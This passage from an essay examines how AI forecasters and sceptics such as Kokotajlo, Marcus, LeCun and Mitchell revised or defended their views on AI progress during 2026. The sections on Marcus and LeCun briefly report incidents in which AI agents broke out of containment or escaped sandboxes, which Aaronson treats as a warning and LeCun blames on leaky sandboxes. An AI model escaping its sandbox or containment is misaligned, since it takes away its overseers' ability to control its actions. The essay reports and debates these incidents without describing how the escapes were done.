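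Two of their reasons concern METR's time horizon. METR had revised its method, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast growth seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

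A rough calculation separates the trend from the impression. At the time, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. A horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, is 12 doublings away. Cutting each doubling by a month and a half brings the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each saves another six months. So about three quarters of the change comes from the trend and a quarter from how impressive one model seemed. (The group's own model is more complicated, and its dates moved by about a year and a half in total.)

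The group gave some weight to the rapid growth in sales of coding agents. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did, but it treated this as weak evidence. The lowered requirement is the main thing to check in judging whether these forecasters are too easily impressed, because nobody has established what time horizon an automated coder would need. The group has since admitted this weakness. Its next forecast changed the dates only slightly, but relied more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Those estimates also have a weakness, because they depend partly on surveys in which the programmers judge their own gains.

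These forecasts can also be unstable. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster first described his views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his figures, he said he was close to Lifland and added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". When forecasts can shift this much on rechecking, a change of a few months between updates may not reflect any new evidence. A reader also pointed out that the AI Futures forecasts now lay between the group's original dates and the later dates it gave at the end of 2025. The group had published both changes with reasons, so readers don't have to rely on the forecasters' memories of their earlier views.

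### Marcus

Aaronson (September 2026) complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about a "neverending shell game" in which people who had denied that AI could do something later say that nobody ever denied it. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize Problems, both of which had happened by the time he wrote. He is recalling a general attitude, though, and doesn't show that any particular sceptic had promised to change their mind.

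Marcus has left a much fuller written record, and has conceded quite a lot. In April 2026, he called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the LLM, in a piece titled *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. But he also claimed that it vindicated his argument, which he has made for 25 years, that neural networks need to be combined with rule-based symbolic AI. Leaked source code showed that Claude Code contained a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which he took as proof that Anthropic had come round to his view.

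Marcus is right that Claude Code is more than a language model, but he gives the rules too much credit. Long chains of "if" and "then" are common in commercial software. Claude Code was already nine months old when Willison began to find it reliable, and Willison attributes the difference to the new model. Anthropic had also kept improving the software around the model, so the rules may also have helped. Someone would have to test old and new models with the same version of the software to separate the two effects.

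After OpenAI's mass release of mathematical papers in October, Marcus wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever trick for a field where computers can check answers (Marcus 2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). To decide, he wanted to know the procedure, architecture, training data and failure rate. These were fair requests, and an answer to any of them could also have changed an honest optimist's mind. The count of about 4,000 attempted problems has since given a rough idea of the failure rate.

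*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived, because Alpöge had to guide Claude for months. The proof also depended on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and fields such as medicine have nothing similar. The piece compares the result to Deep Blue, whose brute force, it says, did not generalise to much else.

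Marcus's best point is the one about checkable answers, which he had made in 2024. But Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus also accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus doesn't mention this in his article about the proof. Others were surprised too. Days before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and a month earlier Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

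Marcus now puts more emphasis on whether AI is worth the investment. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published a week before the Riemann proof, he conceded that AI might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested in it. He has warned about this since August 2023, so he didn't invent the objection to avoid conceding to the new results. But a company can lose money on a very capable system, so the objection has little bearing on what AI can do.

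Marcus's clearest statement of what would change his mind is still the list of ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, which he and Brundage took from criteria in two of his earlier essays. Several of the tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book, have no answer that a computer can check, so they test the limit that he says matters most. Willison's games are a small piece of evidence against that limit, because no program can prove that a game is fun.

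### LeCun

Marcus recalls in a Fortune article (2025) that LeCun once ridiculed his claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall". LeCun still believes in neural networks but now thinks language models are a dead end. He left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company building "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works and predict the effects of actions. In July 2026 he said that language models were useful and handled sequences of symbols well, but would not lead to real intelligence (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

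凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun agreed in Seoul in October that current AI systems do very well at programming and mathematics. He explained that these fields consist of fairly predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. He said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can do a new task without training.

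LeCun can accept every mathematical result of 2026 and still hold this position, and he was making similar arguments about the physical world well before those results. His examples suggest that it ought to count against his view if a general language model learned to drive in an unfamiliar city after a few hours of practice, because he could hardly attribute that to predictable sequences. The 3D modelling that Willison describes is weaker evidence, because a model can arrange shapes well in software without being able to control a machine in a street.

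LeCun's supporters can be just as quick to announce a decisive result. On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they say a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that within three days an AI influencer had declared LeCun right. The study is evidence that a larger model isn't always better. It doesn't show that language models can't reach the same understanding in another way, and one of its two authors runs a company that depends on the answer.

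LeCun is also unmoved by the escapes that Aaronson regards as a warning. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames the incidents on "leaky" and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do. If bad sandboxes make such escapes likely whether or not AI is dangerous, he would learn very little from one more. An agent that broke out of a well-designed sandbox against clear instructions would be a better test for both men.

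### Mitchell

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a former student of Hofstadter's, objects mainly to how researchers test AI. She argues that they should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals. Those people can't ask their subjects what they understand, and they have to rule out simpler explanations when a subject succeeds. The horse Clever Hans, for example, seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

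In October 2025 she and her colleagues published a study of puzzles similar to ARC-AGI. They asked models for both the answer and the rule used to reach it. With text puzzles, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. With picture puzzles, the models got far fewer answers right, yet they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules in text and understated it in pictures.

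Mitchell's approach gives her a fair way to change her mind about AI, because her tests can reveal both abilities and shortcuts that a score hides. If a model kept stating and applying the intended rules after she changed the puzzles' surface details, that would be evidence against her doubts about abstraction. Her study also gives optimists a reason to check how a model reached its answers before they treat a high score as understanding.
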